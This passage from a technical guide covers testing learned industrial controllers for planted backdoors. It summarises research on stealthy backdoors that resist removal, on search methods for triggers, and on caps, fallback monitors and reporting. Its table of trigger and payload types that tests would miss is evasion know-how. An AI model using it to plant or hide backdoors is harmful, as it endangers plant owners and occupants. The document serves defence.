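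For the example plant, a similar check would measure the spread of the residual divergences in ordinary states. Suppose clean controllers typically have a standard deviation of 0.40 °C and the suspect controller has 0.44 °C. With 10,000 independent states and normally distributed residuals, the sampling error is about 0.003 °C, so the random choice of states would not explain the difference, but differences in training might. Even the best algorithm that Gu and colleagues trained 50 times solved its problem in some runs and failed badly in others, so the spreads for two clean controllers of the same plant could easily differ by 10%.

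The owner would therefore need several clean controllers to find out what is normal, and few owners have them. A classical reference cannot replace them, because it provides a common baseline for measuring divergence but doesn't show how much clean learned controllers vary around it. An unusual spread would still be a good reason to spend more time searching for a trigger.

A normal spread would not show that the controller has no backdoor. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) analysed a backdoor that has little effect on clean inputs because it uses a few neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears. On clean inputs, the backdoored network performs like the original network with those neurons removed. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved an upper limit on how much removing the neurons changes the expected reward. The limit is lower when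 the removed neurons have weaker connections.

The limit applies to total reward, so individual actions could still change in ways whose effects on reward cancel out. Comparing actions might detect such changes where a performance test would not. But if the removed neurons contributed almost nothing to the output, the comparison would have little to detect. In experiments on six video games, the backdoored controllers kept between 85% and 100% of the original performance and chose the attacker's action in more than 99% of trigger states.

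Vyas and colleagues also tried two existing defences on this backdoor, both designed to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the network to ignore it. In the table-tennis game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an older backdoored controller scored at least 20 after either defence, while the new one still scored about −20. An attacker can add this kind of backdoor to a finished network without retraining it, so an owner who kept a trusted copy of the file can detect the change by comparing the two files.

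### Searching for sequences that reduce performance

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without a reference controller. It searches for a sequence of events that makes the suspect controller perform badly. The defender needs a simulator and query access to the controller, but not its weights.

The main experiments use two-player games in which simulated robots run towards opposite goals. The trigger is a particular series of movements by the opponent. The search builds a tree of possible movements, simulates what follows each one and gives high scores to those that most reduce the suspect controller's reward. It sometimes tries a new movement, and otherwise picks one close to the best found so far. When a sequence scores highly, its score passes back up the tree, so the search spends more time on similar sequences.

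Chen and colleagues ran the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 simulated games or network runs for each. They compared it with random search and with an older method that trains a second controller to provoke failures. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger. In the mobile-network tasks, the controller manages a simulated base station, and the backdoors differ in how readily they respond to their triggers.

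| Task | Tree search | Trained second controller | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like robot | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Four-legged robot | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger usually works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

For the human-like robot, a set of 1,000 random games contained a working trigger only 3% of the time, so each game had roughly a one in 33,000 chance of containing one. The tree search still found a trigger almost every time, probably because partly correct sequences already made the robot perform worse. The four-legged robot's triggers were much easier to hit by accident, so the high detection rate there is less impressive. The search found no triggers in controllers without backdoors.

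Comparing single actions would be expected to do worse than this against such triggers, because it does not search for sequences. In a plant, a search for sequences could try changes to set-points and switches, or falsified readings, instead of the opponent's movements.

The search would probably do much worse on the example backdoor, because the backdoor's sharp edges provide almost no signal to guide it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers. A search for low rewards could also avoid the trigger region, because the payload saves energy at first.

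A reference controller would help reveal payloads like this, because the tester could score each sequence by the residual divergence it produces as well as by how much it lowers the reward.

Once the search has found a trigger, Chen and colleagues use it to protect the controller while it runs. When the opponent moves in a way that resembles a known trigger, their defense runs a short simulation to find a safer response. This raised the human-like robot's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%, above the 47% of a controller without a backdoor. For the four-legged robot, the older method worked better, with a win rate of 40% compared with 31% for theirs.

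### Which combinations the test would catch

The table gives the likely result for different triggers and payloads. It assumes that the tester draws about 374,000 states, tries each input outside its normal range, and checks large divergences with rollouts. "Caught" means that the backdoor falls in a candidate region, even if the tester can't prove that someone planted it. A large payload is several times the usual divergence, like the jump to 12 °C in the example plant. A small one is close to the edge of the usual range, like the 9 °C payload.

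| Trigger | Published example | Large payload | Small payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a fixed or extreme value | Ma and colleagues | Caught | Probably missed |
| An extra input that is normally off | *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, simulated robots | Caught | Probably missed |
| An ordinary combination of three inputs | Wang and colleagues | Caught | Probably missed |
| An object in a camera image | *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, real robots | Probably missed | Missed |
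| A sequence of movements or readings | Chen and colleagues | Probably missed without a guided search | Missed |
| Narrow bands on five or more inputs | None of those above | Missed | Missed |

The results for large payloads assume that the learned controller normally stays fairly close to its reference. If it fully replaces the reference, as with a robot controller that often uses maximum torque for good reasons, the tester would have to rely mainly on rollouts.

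The test misses any backdoor whose payload stays within the learned controller's normal divergence from the classical controller, whatever the trigger. It also misses backdoors whose triggers are hidden with cryptography, because nobody can find those triggers by querying the controller without the attacker's secret key.

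## Reporting the result and acting on it

The test may leave no candidate regions, or it may leave some that nobody can explain. Either way, the owner has to decide whether to run the learned controller and with what restrictions.

### What a clean result supports

If the tester draws n plant states at random and finds no trigger, they can be 95% confident that the trigger region's probability is at most about 3/n. For 374,000 uniform draws in the example plant, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the size of the example trigger region. A sample of this size would miss such a region one time in twenty.

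The bound assumes that the test would detect a backdoor if the sample included a state from its trigger region. A threshold of three standard deviations misses the 9 °C payload even when the sample contains several such states, so a clean result does not support a bound on payloads that small.

The tester can check the whole procedure by asking a colleague to plant payloads in a copy of the controller, each in a box the tester doesn't know about. If the sample hits 20 of these boxes and the procedure identifies all 20 as candidate regions, the tester can be 95% confident that the procedure recognises at least 86% of hits on similar backdoors.

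Even then, the bound applies only to the share of sampled states that lie in the trigger region. It does not limit the risk from an attacker, which depends on how often the plant enters that region. If its states were spread evenly, the example plant would enter the region by chance less than once a year. An attacker who holds the supply-air set-point at 0.46 raises this to about 42 five-minute steps a year, or three and a half hours. An attacker who can also falsify the load and wet-bulb readings can trigger the backdoor at any time and keep it active.

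Directed searches on ordinary controllers show how little random runs may reveal. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of nine simulated systems from seven industrial domains, including cruise control, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine. Each system came with a traditional controller, and the team trained learned controllers for the same job. Most of the systems broke no hard safety limit in 100 random runs. The team then searched for inputs that would cause a violation, using four search methods with 30 attempts per method and up to 300 simulations per attempt.

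For one learned controller of a car engine's fuel supply, one search method found a violation in all 30 attempts, after about seven simulations on average. Two other methods found none in their 30 attempts. Finding no violations therefore means little unless the tester names the search method.

### What the test report should contain

Someone who took no part in the test should be able to repeat it and challenge its conclusions. The table shows what a report on the example plant might contain.

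| Item | Entry for the example plant |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | Version number and a checksum that identifies the exact network file |
| Reference controller | Operator rule, with its version, its author and the formula from 11 °C at zero load to 6 °C at full load |
| Source of plant states | 374,000 even draws over six inputs, with the random seed, plus sweeps outside each input's normal range |
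| Untested states | Conditions in which the rule is unreliable, and their share of the input space |
| Measure | Set-point difference in °C, minus a difference predicted from load and wet-bulb temperature |
| Threshold | Three standard deviations, or 1.2 °C near the candidate region |
| Reasons accepted | A limit missing from the rule, or a similar or lower cost within all limits over three hours |
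| Outcome | 1,013 states flagged, 960 cleared by the cost check, 53 reviewed by hand |
| Unresolved | Load 0.79–0.81, wet-bulb 0.60–0.62, supply-air set-point 0.45–0.47, where the controller always chooses about 12 °C |

The report should also say when the tester fixed the threshold and the accepted reasons, so that readers can see the tester did not choose them to fit the results. The owner should restrict who can read the last row, since anyone with access to the plant could use it to set off the backdoor. The supplier should not see the list of untested states, because an attacker who had it would know where to put the next trigger.

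### Responding to a candidate region

The simplest response is to reject the controller. The owner does not need to prove sabotage, because a training fault that leaves the rooms damp is also a good reason to refuse delivery. If the controller's savings come mainly from a few constant settings, the owner may be able to copy them into a classical controller, as Gu and colleagues did.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor if it starts from the suspect network. *BAFFLE* (2022) reports that further training on clean data, for a tenth as long as the original training, only slightly improved backdoored controllers' performance with the trigger present, and the backdoors still worked. Ma and colleagues trained their backdoored controllers for up to five million more steps. In one task, this gradually weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. A more aggressive version, which varied the learning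 rate, significantly damaged normal performance in one task.

Owners may also be unable to make such repairs, because all four retraining defences that Chen and colleagues compare need the network's weights, and two also need clean data. A safer course is to train a new network from random starting weights, using data and a simulator that the original supplier did not provide. The new network is a different controller, so it needs its own test.

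The owner can instead let the reference control the plant in the candidate region. In the example plant, a short program would apply the operator rule's set-point whenever all three trigger inputs were in their bands. Widening each band by one percentage point on both sides allows for errors in the estimated edges. The rule would then apply in 64 millionths of the input space, or about seven steps a year if states were spread evenly, so the lost savings would be negligible. The program should use the same readings as the learned controller, so that if an attacker falsifies a reading to set off the backdoor, the false reading also switches control to the rule.

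Handing the affected region over to the classical controller removes only the backdoor that the tester found. A supplier who planted one backdoor may have planted others, so this response suits a probable training fault better than a confirmed backdoor.

### Limiting departures everywhere

A cap on departures from the reference protects against triggers that nobody has found. With a cap of 1.5 °C around the operator rule, the plant receives

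r(s) + max(−1.5, min(1.5, b(s) − r(s)))

where b(s) is the learned controller's set-point and r(s) is the rule's. In the trigger region the plant then receives 8.5 °C instead of 12 °C, and the departure from the rule falls from 5 to 1.5 °C. If it lasted all day, the rooms would warm by about 0.75 °C instead of 2.5 °C. On a very humid day 8.5 °C might still leave them damp, so the owner could set a tighter upper limit in such weather.

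The cap forgoes any energy savings the learned controller would have made by exceeding it. The controller departs from the rule by more than 1.5 °C in 2% of states, or about 175 hours a year if they are spread evenly. If it would have made the water 1 °C warmer than the cap allows in those hours, and this would have cut a 300 kW chiller's power by 3%, the owner forgoes savings of about 1,600 kWh a year. That is 0.06% of what the chiller would use running at 300 kW all year.

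Capping the learned controller's departures from the classical rule loses much more of the savings if they depend on a few large departures. In Guo and colleagues' district cooling plant, a cap of 5 kg per second would force the learned controller to release at least 25 kg of cold water per second whenever the rule called for full discharge, and the tank could run out before the price peak. Before choosing a cap, the owner should simulate the plant over a year of weather and demand, with and without the cap.

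The reference ASHRAE rule should run from its own previous set-point, as in the test, and not from the learned controller's. Otherwise the cap will move with the learned controller. For example, if the payload has raised the set-point to 8.5 °C, a rule that starts from there can lower it only to 7.1 °C in one step, and the cap then allows 8.6 °C. At this rate the set-point would reach 12 °C in about three hours.

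Owners should not assume that a learned controller already has a cap. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 controller models built in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. They looked for a category of components that includes limits on a signal's size or how fast it changes. Ten of the 31 traditional models had at least one such component, and four of the 31 AI-enabled models did. None of the 23 models that used deep reinforcement learning had one, although these all shared one template.

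Yusuf and Gaaloul explain that designers of AI controllers often handle limits during training, for instance by penalising violations in the reward. This trains the network to stay within a limit in the states covered in training, but a backdoor can still make it exceed that limit. The cap should therefore be enforced by separate code that the supplier cannot change.

### How well switching works

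The benchmark also gives some evidence on combining controllers. Song and colleagues scored the controllers on five kinds of requirement: hard safety limits, deviation from the target, steadiness, recovery from disturbances and doing the job. In the random runs, the traditional controllers were at least as good on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The learned controllers did better on the steam condenser and the water tank, where the PID loops overshot, and worse on the wind turbine and automatic parking.

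The researchers then tried three ways of combining the two controllers on four systems. The first switched between them according to the situation, for example using the one that recovered faster whenever the error was large. The second averaged their outputs, and the third picked a controller at random every 0.1 or 1 second. The table shows how many attempts out of 120, across all four search methods, found a safety violation.

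| System | Traditional alone | Best learned alone | Switching by situation | Average | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Switching by situation beat the traditional controller in all four systems. Song and colleagues recommend it because it did better than the other combinations in most cases when they considered all the requirements, but it never beat the best learned controller on hard safety alone. In fuel control, switching randomly every second was far worse than using either controller in the table alone. An owner who adds a hand-over therefore has to test the combined system, including repeated switching.

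None of these controllers had a known backdoor, and the switching rules were designed to improve performance. Engineers who switch between controllers for safety often use the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers have to design the monitor's switching rule for each application.

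Much of that design is deciding when to switch controllers. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that inertia and delays can make a hand-over too late even if the system is still within its limits. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still keep the system safe. For example, if a backdoor's payload drains a cold-water tank at noon and the monitor waits until the rooms are warm at five o'clock, the rule-based controller takes over with no stored cold water left to cool them.

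A monitor that switches to a fallback controller earlier leaves the learned controller less freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a way to regain some of that freedom by choosing among several fallback controllers and calculating the region they can safely handle during operation. The method kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

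Another approach is to switch away from the learned controller when the plant state looks unfamiliar. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets 22 magnets. They compressed each measurement of the beam to three numbers and calculated its covariance-weighted distance from normal data. The distance was mostly between 2 and 4 in normal operation and rose to between 5 and 6 when one magnet moved far from its usual place. When the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, a slower controller that needs no model of the accelerator takes over.

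This would not stop the example backdoor, because its trigger is an ordinary combination of load, humidity and set-point. A monitor that switches when the learned controller deviates too far from the operator rule would stop the backdoor at the first step.

### When to repeat the test

A test result applies only to the network file, reference and instruments used in the test. The tester has to repeat the test after any retraining or software update. Replacing a sensor can also change the result, because the learned controller may have adapted to the old sensor's error, as BCOOLER did. If engineers change the operator rule or the plant's limits, the expected differences between the controllers change.

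Running the full test after every update is impractical for a controller that retrains daily, like BCOOLER. Manual review takes most of the time, so the owner could run the automatic steps every night and have people examine only the flagged regions that were absent from the last approved version. The plant can keep running the approved version until the new one passes.

The owner can also run the rule alongside the learned controller during operation and raise an alarm when the residual divergence is large. With a threshold of three standard deviations, normally distributed residuals would cause about 280 false alarms a year, and the heavy-tailed residuals described earlier would cause about 1,450, or four a day.

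Official guidance supports much of this. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary advice that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The main recommendations that bear on learned controllers are:

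- test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the working plant
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, and keep a way to fall back to traditional automation or manual operation
- log the AI system's inputs and outputs, watch for drift and keep validating its performance
- require suppliers to explain how their products use AI, to report signs that it can take inappropriate actions, and to let the operator switch it off

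CISA leaves the choice of thresholds to operators. Comparing the learned controller with the old one gives them one way to choose, since the owner can measure how much a departure of 1.5 or 2 °C would affect the rooms.

CISA also advises operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. Nobody could usefully approve all 288 set-points that the example controller chooses each day. With the 1.5 °C cap in place, an operator would need to approve only the departures larger than the cap, about six a day, and the owner could keep some of the savings from those departures.

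Operators can lose the skill of running a plant by hand if they rely on AI for too long, and CISA recommends training to prevent this. The owner of the example plant could schedule regular days when the plant runs under the operator rule. Those days would give operators practice, show that the fallback still works, and provide new logs for checking the reference before the next test.
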